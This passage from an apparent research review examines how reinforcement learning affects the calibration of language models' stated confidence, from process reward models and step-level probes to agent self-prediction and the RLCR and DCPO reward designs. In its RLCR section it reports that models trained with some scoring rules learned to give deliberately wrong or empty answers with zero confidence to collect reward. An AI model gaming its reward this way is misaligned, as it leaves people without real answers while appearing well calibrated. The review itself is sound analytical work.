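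According to the abstract, this reduces ECE by up to 9 percentage points, but the largest reduction in the published results is 8.4 points, from 24.4% to 16.0% for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA. The average reduction over all twelve comparisons is 4.8 points. Average accuracy did not fall, although the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.7 points.

The correction can't remove overconfidence completely, because of what it does with wrong answers. Suppose a share a of the labels that look alike to the model are right, and there are K options. The loss is lowest when the label's probability is

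a + (1 − a)/K

With two options and a = 0.7, this is 0.85, so the model would still be overconfident by 15 points after perfect training. At the accuracies reached on OpenAI Moderation, the remaining ECE would be 5 to 6 points, and the measured values were 7.1 to 8.7. Training the token to predict the true label in every case would remove this bias, but it would cause the contradictions that Yaldiz and colleagues wanted to avoid.

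On familiar data, adjusting confidence after training can reduce calibration error more than the correction does. Yaldiz and colleagues used part of OpenAI Moderation to fit isotonic regression, which maps each confidence to a new value without reversing their order. On the rest of that dataset, it cut the ECE of ordinary GRPO to between 4.1% and 4.9%, lower than the correction alone achieved for any model size. On XSTest, it gave a lower ECE than the correction for two of the three sizes. AUROC would also be needed to tell which method produces more useful confidence.

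### Questions with several valid answers

So far, each question has had one correct label or one observed outcome. But a patient's symptoms may fit several diagnoses, and a doctor would want to know all of them. Rewarding a model for one correct answer does not train it to mention the others.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on DDXPlus, a dataset that lists the plausible diagnoses for each patient. One version gave a single diagnosis and was rewarded if it was on the list. The other gave three different diagnoses in one reply and was rewarded for each one on the list. When they collected 30 diagnoses per patient from each model, the single-answer model produced about 4 different ones on average and the three-answer model about 8.

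Some of this difference comes from the reward, which was zero if the three-answer model repeated a diagnosis within a reply. The comparison also leaves out the model before training, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowness reinforcement learning caused. Still, it shows a problem with measuring confidence by agreement among samples. If 25 of 30 samples name pneumonia, agreement is 0.83, but tuberculosis may be just as plausible. ECE wouldn't reveal this, because it counts pneumonia as correct.

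The single-answer model hadn't lost the alternatives altogether. When Puri and colleagues merely asked it for three diagnoses, 99% of them were different, compared with 62% when they sampled it three times. The score for correct diagnoses per set also rose, from 0.62 to 0.67, while the model trained on three answers scored 0.79. (The paper defines this score as a share, but it exceeds 1 on programming tasks, so it is probably a count.)

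The first diagnosis from the model trained to give three answers was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. The single-answer model also dropped to 42% when asked for three answers, so the lower accuracy may come from the reply format rather than the training.

The three-answer model was less overconfident than the single-answer model, although its reward also ignored confidence. The ECE of the stated confidence in its first diagnosis was 0.16, compared with 0.34. Its accuracy was also lower, so its average confidence must have been lower too, perhaps 0.58 rather than 0.84. Having to name alternatives may make a model less sure of its first choice, as asking for four guesses seemed to do in the experiments by Tian and colleagues. Puri and colleagues trained all these models without dividing by the standard deviation, so the single-answer model is another case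 in which omitting that step didn't prevent overconfidence.

Results were weaker when a question had one correct answer and the model lacked the information to find it. Puri and colleagues tested this by removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from questions in HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several texts. Three-answer training reduced the first answer's ECE from 0.48 to only 0.38. Adding a Brier score penalty on stated confidence reduced ECE to 0.13 for the single-answer model but only to 0.31 for the three-answer model. The three-answer model's confidences tended to add up to 1, which is far too high because the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

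## Confidence at intermediate reasoning steps

A confidence that comes only with the final answer arrives too late to save the thousands of tokens a model may spend on a solution that went wrong early. Someone who wants to stop the model, restart it or call in a person needs a confidence for the unfinished solution. The usual standard for judging it is the prefix success probability, the chance that continuing from a partial solution ends in a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define it as

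p = P(the model reaches a correct answer | question, steps so far)

The probability of reaching the correct final answer is different from the correctness of the latest step. In the divisor example, the step 360 = 2² × 3² × 5 is wrong, but a model that multiplies the factors will get 180, and may then fix the exponent and still reach 24. A model could also start testing every number from 1 to 360, with each step correct, and run out of tokens before it finished. The probability also depends on which model continues the solution and with what settings, since a strong model can finish from a point where a weak one fails.

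### Estimating it by continuation

An evaluator takes a solution the model has written, cuts it off at the end of a step, has the model continue from there several times, and grades each final answer. The share of correct answers estimates the prefix success probability, which the evaluator compares with the model's confidence at the cut. Park and colleagues sampled 8 solutions to each question and 8 continuations after every step. With ten steps per solution, this takes 640 continuations per question.

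If 3 of 8 continuations succeed and the confidence at the cut was 0.9, the estimated probability of success is 3/8 = 0.375, with a standard error of √(0.375 × 0.625/8) = 0.17. The confidence was almost certainly too high, because a true probability of 0.9 would produce three or fewer successes only about 0.04% of the time. But the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.09 to 0.76, so eight continuations are too few to estimate the size of the error precisely.

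This noise largely averages out in expected calibration error (ECE), which compares average confidence with average success over many prefixes, but it adds p(1 − p)/8 to each prefix's squared error in the Brier score. A perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.5 would score 0.031 against success rates from 8 continuations and 0.25 against single outcomes, so the two kinds of Brier score aren't comparable. Prefixes from the same question also tend to succeed or fail together, so for a fixed budget it is probably better to test more questions than to sample more continuations of each prefix.

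Prefix success probability can't rise on average as a solution proceeds. If it is 0.375 now, its average over all the steps the model might write next is also 0.375, with good steps raising it and bad steps lowering it. Any step-level confidence can be checked against this property. If confidence averages 0.5 after the first step and 0.8 at the end, over the same full set of solutions, at least one of those figures must be miscalibrated.

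### Sources of confidence at a step

One way to measure a model's confidence at an intermediate step is to make it answer early. In *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) insert the words "Final Answer" after each step and sample five continuations of up to 10 tokens each. They compute confidence from the entropy of those tokens, so it is close to 1 when the model has settled on an answer.

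A forced answer measures what the model can answer now, which may differ greatly from what it would answer after more work. A model that has just factorised 360 correctly might get the number of divisors wrong if it had to answer immediately, but nearly always reach 24 if it could continue. Forced-answer accuracy should therefore rise during a good solution, unlike average prefix success probability.

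Token probabilities are also available at every step, but they can be high on a routine calculation that follows a mistake, as in the divisor example. An agent, a model that acts over several turns, can also output an estimate of its chance of success after each action.

A probe is a small network that predicts a model's success from its internal states. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains a two-layer probe to predict how often the model is correct when its reasoning is cut off at a given point and it is forced to answer. A probe can find information that doesn't appear in the text, but it needs labelled examples, and a probe trained on one version of a model may not work well on the next.

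The last source is a process reward model, a separate model that scores partial solutions. Developers train these models on steps labelled by people, by other language models or from the results of sampled continuations. If the labels record only whether each step is right, a high score means that the solution contains no mistakes so far. On a hard problem, a solution with a high score may still have a low chance of reaching the correct answer.

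### How far process reward models overestimate success

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model, on six language models' solutions to MATH-500 and the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. To recalibrate it, they sampled continuations for 500 MATH training questions and fine-tuned a small part of the reward model separately for each language model. The recalibrated version predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. The table uses the 50% quantile and shows accuracy for a single attempt.

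| Language model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 ECE | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 → 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 → 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 → 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 → 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 → 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 → 0.076 |
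| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 → 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 → 0.069 |

Overestimates made up 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH-500 and at least 96% on AIME. Park and colleagues write that overestimation gets worse for weaker language models. This is roughly true on MATH-500, but on AIME the weakest model had the smallest error and the strongest had the largest. The process reward model must have given many of the 1-billion-parameter model's AIME steps low scores, since its average score there was at most about 0.24.

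Some of the overestimation for the R1 models, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning, may come from how the test ran them. R1-Qwen-7B solved 14% of the AIME problems in this test, but Wu and colleagues measured 46% for the same model on the same two years of problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. A shorter limit or a different prompt could explain the gap. If the process reward model's average score was about 0.65, as the figures suggest, it would exceed a 46% success rate by only 19 points. The scores might then overestimate success much less for users who let the model finish.

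Recalibration cut average ECE from 0.168 to 0.108 on MATH-500 and from 0.377 to 0.069 on AIME. The AIME improvement is partly easy to achieve, because a predictor that scored almost every AIME prefix near zero would also have a low ECE. Such scores would be nearly correct for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved almost nothing. The improvement also depends on the measure. When Park and colleagues weighted all bins equally, the error on MATH-500 rose after recalibration for Qwen-2.5-7B (from 0.098 to 0.123) and R1-Qwen-7B (from 0.110 to 0.113). However, their uncalibrated figures for this measure are identical to ECE for all six language models on MATH-500, so those figures may be copying errors.

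Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression, often failed on AIME. They map each score to a single new value, so a score of 0.9 gets the same correction on an easy problem as on a hard one. Fine-tuning lets the correction depend on the question and the position of the step.

Calibration matters here because Park and colleagues use the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. To have at least one correct solution with probability C, one needs

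n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

independent samples, rounded up. With C = 0.99, a score of 0.9 calls for 2 samples. If the true probability is 0.375, two samples contain a correct solution only 61% of the time, and 10 are needed.

This rule needs recalibrated scores, though ranking solutions does not. With the original scores and a maximum of 64 samples, the rule drew little more than one sample per question, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of MATH-500, compared with 47.6% when it always drew 64. With the recalibrated scores (using the cautious 10% quantile), it solved 46.2% with 64% of the maximum number of samples. The rule saved few samples on AIME, where it used at least 91% of the maximum for every model.

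These results concern already trained language models and a separate process reward model, so they don't show that reinforcement learning made any model overconfident. Training the language model could even make an unchanged process reward model look better calibrated, by raising the success rate towards scores that had been too high.

### Right answers that later become wrong

A comparison of training methods by Wu and colleagues does include the model before reinforcement learning. They started from R1-Qwen-7B and trained it on DAPO-Math-17K. At each step they combined the confidence of the forced answer with its correctness, which they measured as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the true answer. The combined score, called step potential, is

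Φ = 1.5 × correctness × confidence + 0.5 × correctness − confidence

The value is 1 when confidence and correctness are both 1, and −1 when confidence is 1 but correctness is 0. Wu and colleagues call the latter state "false confidence" and place it late in a solution, when the model has committed to a wrong answer. They don't report how often it occurs or whether training makes it more common, though those results would be the most direct evidence on overconfidence.

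Wu and colleagues do count the opposite case, in which Φ passed 0.9 at some step but the final answer was wrong. Here the model had in effect solved the problem, then kept checking and switched to a wrong answer. The table covers AIME 2024 and 2025, with 16 answers to each of the 60 problems. RF-B is a variant of REINFORCE that normalises advantages over the whole batch, and SPAE is the method they propose. The fourth column is an estimate of how often a model that had reached the right answer ended with a wrong one, assuming that every correct solution passed 0.9.

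| Version | Accuracy | Share of wrong answers that were right earlier | Share of right answers later lost | Tokens of checking in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1,511 |
| DAPO | 48.9% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 1,787 |
| RF-B | 48.7% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 1,313 |
| SPAE | 51.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 614 |

Before training, the prefix success probability was only about 0.91 even when a forced answer was nearly certain to be right. Using the forced answer's confidence to predict the final result would therefore overestimate the chance of success by several percentage points.

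Ordinary reinforcement learning had no clear effect on these reversals, since the rate rose slightly under DAPO and fell under RF-B. The difference between DAPO and the untrained model is about 5 answers out of 960, well within the noise. A separate experiment with the same model and accuracy gives a starting rate of 5.4% instead of 8.1%, a discrepancy that is unexplained. Against the lower baseline, DAPO would appear to have nearly doubled the rate.

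In that experiment, stopping the model as soon as Φ passed 0.9 removed the reversals and raised accuracy from 46.0% to 48.4%. This confirms that some checking does harm, but nobody could use the rule in practice, because computing Φ requires the true answer. Φ seems to be a reasonable marker of when the model has solved a problem, because a much larger language model, asked to find the first sentence that established the answer, chose the same step 86% of the time.

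SPAE uses Φ during training, when the answers are known. It rewards steps that raise Φ and reduces the credit for steps written after Φ has passed 0.9. This cut the reversals and the checking, but SPAE isn't a calibration method. For a given correctness, Φ changes linearly with confidence, so it is highest at full confidence when correctness is above two thirds and at zero confidence when correctness is below that. As with the biased coin, extreme confidence scores higher than confidence that matches the odds.

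### Training a margin between prefixes

Wang, Zuo and colleagues use step-level confidence to improve calibration itself. Their method cuts each solution at several points during GRPO training and samples four forced answers at each cut. It calls a prefix solvable if at least half of these are correct. The margin is the probe's average confidence on solvable prefixes minus its average confidence on the others, and the total reward is

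R = answer reward + 0.1 × margin

where the answer reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the forced answers at four cuts are correct 0%, 25%, 75% and 100% of the time, and the probe's confidences are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The margin is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so a correct solution earns 1.04.

Adding 0.05 to all four confidences would leave the margin unchanged, so the reward favours separation between prefixes but doesn't fix the level of confidence. The probe's cross-entropy training loss sets that level, because it is lowest when the probe's predictions match the success rates. If every prefix of a solution is solvable, the second average counts as zero, so the margin equals the probe's average confidence and the reward directly favours higher confidence.

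The experiment compares R1-Qwen-7B before training, after ordinary GRPO and after GRPO with the margin. Each cell below gives accuracy, mean confidence and ECE for final answers. The published table doesn't include mean confidence, but it can be calculated from the table's other values as accuracy + 2 × PCE − ECE, where PCE (positive calibration error) is the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins.

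| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.866 / 0.734 / 0.132 | 0.891 / 0.688 / 0.203 | 0.891 / 0.758 / 0.133 |
| AMC | 0.669 / 0.712 / 0.067 | 0.798 / 0.769 / 0.045 | 0.785 / 0.735 / 0.070 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.490 / 0.493 / 0.059 | 0.566 / 0.498 / 0.096 | 0.560 / 0.496 / 0.068 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.398 / 0.481 / 0.095 | 0.479 / 0.587 / 0.108 | 0.492 / 0.529 / 0.061 |
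| AIME 2025 | 0.293 / 0.448 / 0.155 | 0.373 / 0.568 / 0.195 | 0.360 / 0.477 / 0.123 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 0.326 / 0.508 / 0.182 | 0.380 / 0.258 / 0.130 | 0.389 / 0.438 / 0.051 |

GRPO raised average ECE on the five mathematics benchmarks from 0.101 to 0.130, but overconfidence did not rise overall. Average PCE barely changed (0.066 to 0.065), and mean confidence after training equalled mean accuracy, at 0.621. The probe was underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones because its confidence had become less sensitive to difficulty. Its mean confidence on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 differed by 0.29 before GRPO and by only 0.12 afterwards, although the accuracies still differed by more than 0.5. With the margin reward, the difference in confidence stayed at 0.28.

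The code results also show that GRPO doesn't always increase overconfidence. All the training was on mathematics, and on LiveCodeBench GRPO moved the probe from strong overconfidence to underconfidence. With a different starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO raised ECE slightly on AIME 2024 (0.073 to 0.081), lowered it on AIME 2025 (0.169 to 0.132) and raised it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (0.218 to 0.272).

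The probes in this comparison were trained differently. The margin method's probe was trained alongside the model for all 600 training steps, while the probes for the untrained and GRPO models were each trained afterwards, on about 10,000 prefixes from only 80 problems. Part of GRPO's higher error may therefore come from a worse probe.

Another experiment avoids this problem by training every version's probe alongside the model. Replacing the margin with a Brier penalty on the same intermediate prefixes gave an ECE of 0.064 on AIME 2024, almost the same as the margin's 0.061. The margin did better on AIME 2025 (0.123 against 0.171) and OlympiadBench (0.068 against 0.100). A Brier penalty on the final answer alone did much worse on all three, with ECEs of 0.20 to 0.32. Supervising intermediate steps seems to matter more than the choice between margin and Brier score.

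Wang, Zuo and colleagues also forced models to answer after various numbers of tokens, and the margin method had the lowest ECE at nearly every length. Its confidence was more useful than GRPO's for choosing among answers to the same question. Weighting votes by confidence, rather than taking a plain majority vote, raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% with the margin method and from 71.9% to 72.3% with GRPO.

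### Coding agents

Coding agents run commands, read the output and try again, so they often repair a mistake from one turn in the next. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses the record of the whole attempt to predict whether such an agent completed its task. The paper tests three coding models on 200 tasks in a Bash shell, 1,014 database queries in SQL and 971 Python programming tasks, with at most 10 turns each. Automatic checks determined whether each attempt succeeded.

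They compared four predictors. The simplest rescales the agent's token log probabilities. The second, from earlier work, uses patterns in the token probabilities over the attempt. The other two use internal states. One measures how much these states change from step to step, and the other averages the states at the end of each action and applies logistic regression. The table shows each predictor's results averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type.

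| Predictor | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled log probability | 0.55 | 0.036 | 0.220 |
| Patterns in token probabilities | 0.70 | 0.055 | 0.200 |
| Changes in internal states | 0.70 | 0.056 | 0.201 |
| Internal states at actions | 0.76 | 0.042 | 0.179 |

Log probability has the lowest ECE but barely distinguishes successes from failures. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python, its ECE was 0.002 and its AUROC was 0.520. The model succeeded on 35.6% of those tasks, and stating a confidence of 0.356 every time would give a Brier score of 0.229, almost the same as the measured 0.230. Rescaling had removed nearly all the calibration error by making the confidence almost constant. Confidence estimated from the internal states at actions had a higher ECE (0.040) but also a higher AUROC (0.784).

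These agents had finished training, and there is no comparison with the same models before reinforcement learning. The predictors also use the complete attempt, including error messages and test output from the last turns. They may be much less accurate when an agent has taken only one or two actions, which is when stopping it would save the most.

### Step depth and task difficulty

When an evaluator pools steps from many attempts, confidence estimates can score well even if they contain no information about whether a given attempt is going well. One reason is that they can reflect how difficult the question is, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions.

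Depth is the other reason. Suppose a successful attempt takes 5 steps and a failed one takes 20, and that confidence simply falls by the same amount at every step in both. Of the 5 × 20 = 100 pairs of steps, the successful attempt's step comes earlier in 85, and the two tie in 5, so

AUROC = (85 + 5/2) / 100 = 0.875

Confidence at step 3 is the same in the successful attempt as in the failed one, so it can't help anyone decide whether to stop. If we compare only the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC drops to 0.5.

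*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measured both effects on agents that state a confidence after every action. The agents worked on non-coding tasks from ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (finding products on a simulated shopping site). Each stated confidence is a prefix success probability, because its target is the success of the whole attempt.

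In the first experiment, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded attempts, with a reward that included the Brier score of its stated confidence. The table shows pooled AUROC. The last column shows it after removing the part of the trained model's confidence that can be predicted from step number and output length.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length alone | After training, depth and length removed |
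|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, the number of steps and words predicted success better than the trained model's confidence did. The confidence still added some information, since its AUROC stayed above 0.6 after correcting for these counts, while the untrained model's fell to about 0.5. Mammen and colleagues' results need a similar comparison, because failed attempts may also take more turns, and the internal states may reflect the number of turns.

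Token entropy, by contrast, became a worse predictor of success. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Training cut entropy to roughly a sixth of its earlier level. Afterwards, the AUROC for predicting success from low entropy was 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, meaning that entropy tended to be lower on steps from failed attempts. This resembles the sharpening seen in mathematics, but the reward here was partly for copying recorded actions, so the result may not hold when training rewards correct answers.

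### An agent before and after reinforcement learning

Hathidara also trained the ALFWorld agent on its own live attempts, six per task. Four versions combined the reward for success with a Brier-type reward for stated confidence. A control version was rewarded only for success and for writing its confidence in the right format, which makes it the closest to ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Before training | Control | Four versions with confidence reward |
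|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.201 | 0.188 | 0.189–0.203 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Success rate, 10% most confident early steps | 0.493 | 0.465 | 0.561–0.657 |
| AUROC within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

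The control's calibration hardly changed. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't harm calibration, because the control's accuracy didn't improve either, and a run that barely changes accuracy may not change confidence much.

Most of the fall in ECE came from learning how rare success is. Although 20.1% of attempts succeeded, they contained only 5.7% of the steps, which implies that failed attempts lasted about four times as long. An agent that stated 0.057 at every step would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.054, which matches the worst Brier score among the four trained versions and is close to the best.

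Selective execution, or acting only on the most confident steps, gives better evidence of a real gain. With training, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66% among the 10% most confident early steps, and from 36% to between 42% and 45% among the top 25%. Training brought no improvement when selecting the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, because the untrained agent already ranked whole tasks well once it had seen some feedback. After training, some of this ranking ability was present in the agent's first confidence estimate, before it had seen the result of any action. AUROC for that estimate rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

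None of the four versions was detectably better than the untrained agent at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, though each version had only 15 to 20 tasks with both kinds of attempt. The trained agent's confidence could therefore help decide which tasks to hand to a person, but there is little evidence that it could help decide when to abandon one attempt and start another.

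Results were more encouraging on TextWorld, where within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13) and the share of successful attempts rose from 15% to 26%. The AUROC gain was largest at the first step and disappeared when Hathidara included all steps.

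## Trials of remedies

Testing a remedy for overconfidence also tests the explanation behind it. If training has raised confidence without changing how the answers rank by confidence, rescaling the confidence scores afterwards should be enough. If the cause is a reward that ignores confidence, including confidence in the reward should help. The trials give some support to both explanations, but much less to the claim that there is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

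### Rescaling and separate classifiers

Rescaling can work well when confidence still tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones, as it did with a temperature of 2.5 for Anthropic's RLHF model in 2022, but it can do little once that ranking is lost. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA with ordinary RLVR. The trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, so the best possible rescaling would replace every number with the model's average accuracy, 63.0%. That would cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to about 0 and the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The average probability of the answer's tokens was a better candidate for rescaling, with an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36, but the comparison doesn't include a rescaled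 version.

A separate classifier can change how answers rank by confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the RLVR model's solution to a question was right, given both the question and the solution. They also trained a linear probe on the RLVR model's final-layer state. The table shows results for models trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The first four columns of figures are averages over three mathematics test sets, and the last two are averages over five datasets on other topics. RLCR, in the bottom two rows, changes the reward instead.

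| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE, other topics | AUROC, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, stated | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, stated | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR, answer-token probability | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
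| RLVR, separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR, stated | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RLCR with warm-up, stated | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The classifier's AUROC of 0.78 shows that the RLVR model's solutions still contain signs of whether they are right, even though its stated confidence doesn't reflect them. The classifier is a 7-billion-parameter model, so it may find some errors by checking the working. The probe, which reached 0.65, is a stricter test of what the RLVR model retains because it is only a linear function of that model's own state. Both AUROCs fell almost to chance on other topics. Using the classifier also requires running a second large model for every answer.

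Part of the improvement in Brier score is easy to get. Using each mathematics test set's average accuracy as the confidence for every answer in it would give an average Brier score of 0.18. The classifier does better than this, at 0.15, but the probe, at 0.19, does not.

Ma and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a weaker classifier, a three-layer network that took token log probabilities from their GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B as input. Its AUROC averaged 0.575 over five mathematics benchmarks, against 0.749 for the token probabilities used directly. They argue that RLVR distorts the model's internal representation so badly that corrections after training can't work. But their classifier's input did not include the internal states. Its training target was the average accuracy over a question's sampled solutions, which is the same for every answer to that question, so the target carried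 no information about which of those answers were right. The low AUROC therefore reflects the design of this classifier more than the effect of training on the model.

### A Brier penalty in the reward

Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the method that Damani and colleagues propose, asks the model to state a confidence c after its answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty (c − outcome)². A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

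p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, and that expected reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.64 when the model states 0.8, while one with a 60% chance gets at most 0.36.

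Replacing the Brier score with a log score can remove this incentive. The expected reward for an honest answer is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is right. This is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65, so in that range the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment in which the model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. With the log score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with confidence 0, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

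Accuracy on HotPotQA did not collapse with the log score. It was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. It did collapse when the model was trained with a Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Doubling the normal weight on the penalty would also encourage wrong answers. An answer with probability p of being correct, given with confidence p, would then earn 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5, while a deliberate error with confidence 0 would earn 0. RLCR uses the largest weight at which a deliberate error never earns more than an honest answer.

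On HotPotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, against 0.37 for RLVR, and an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.50. Its accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% for RLVR, a difference well within the noise of a 1,000-question test. Because the RLVR model had not been trained to state a confidence, Damani and colleagues also prompted it to analyse its uncertainty first, as the RLCR model does, but its ECE fell only to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, it used less than half as many tokens and its ECE was still 0.09. Most of the gain therefore comes from the reward, not the extra reasoning.

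The RLCR model's confidence didn't adapt well to datasets of very different difficulty. After training on HotPotQA, the model had an ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and answered 12% of them correctly. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91% of the time and its ECE was 0.30. Only 9% of those answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. Ordinary RLVR scored better on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09, because it stated nearly full confidence on everything and the questions were easy.

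The warm-up in the table's last row was a short stage of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR on 500 solutions, each with an analysis of uncertainty written by DeepSeek R1. It gave the best calibration but cut accuracy on other topics from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a short warning against this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

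### The accuracy cost in later runs

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, and it solved 32.8% of problems on AIME 2024. The GRPO model solved 40.0% when it also had to state a confidence and 42.5% when it didn't. The 32.8% is a little odd, since four attempts at each of 30 problems can give 32.5% or 33.3% but nothing in between. The 7-point gap between 32.8% and 40.0% is about nine answers out of 120, which could be chance.

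On the five mathematics benchmarks, RLCR averaged 56.5% accuracy. GRPO averaged 57.4% when the model was asked for a confidence, though RLCR scored higher on three of the five. Without that request, GRPO averaged 60.4% and scored higher than RLCR on all five, as well as on all three code benchmarks and in all ten mathematics comparisons using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. Few of these differences would be convincing alone, and they come from only four pairs of training runs. But GRPO's lead in all 18 comparisons without the confidence request is hard to attribute to noise, so RLCR probably reduced accuracy somewhat in this setup.

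One possible reason is that the reward for solving a problem depends on the stated confidence. A right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one with the same confidence c, whereas under ordinary RLVR the difference is always 1. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1. A model that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore gets little extra reward when it occasionally solves one. This would fit the small loss on MATH-500, where RLCR solved 90.2% and GRPO 90.4%, and the larger one on AIME. It would also fit the results of Damani and colleagues, who didn't test on AIME. Halving the weight of the Brier penalty would be a simple check, because the difference would then always be at least 0.5.

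The explanation is weaker if Ma and colleagues divided RLCR's rewards by the group's standard deviation. They define GRPO with this division and don't mention removing it for RLCR, while Damani and colleagues left it out. Dividing enlarges small differences in reward, which would restore much of the lost signal on hard problems but could also harm calibration. When all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only through the stated confidences, and the division gives the least confident answers a full-sized advantage even if the differences are tiny. When all the answers are right, it does the same for the most confident ones. Ma and colleagues report that RLCR pushed stated confidence towards extreme values, whereas Damani and colleagues found confidences spread over the whole range. Bereket and Leskovec's experiments with known rates showed that this division can badly distort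 a calibration reward, so the rerun may not be a fair test of RLCR.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the alternative from Ma and colleagues, gives the two parts of a reply different rewards. The tokens of the reasoning and answer get the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. The tokens that state the confidence get an advantage computed from

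−|c − target|

where the target lies halfway between the answer's own correctness and the share of its group that is right. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. Ma and colleagues include the group's share because it is less noisy than a single outcome.

The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B. C²GSPG, an earlier method, modifies GRPO's objective using the model's token probabilities. Accuracy and ECE are averages over the five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO's first ECE is corrected as described earlier.

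| Method and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.726 | 0.736 |
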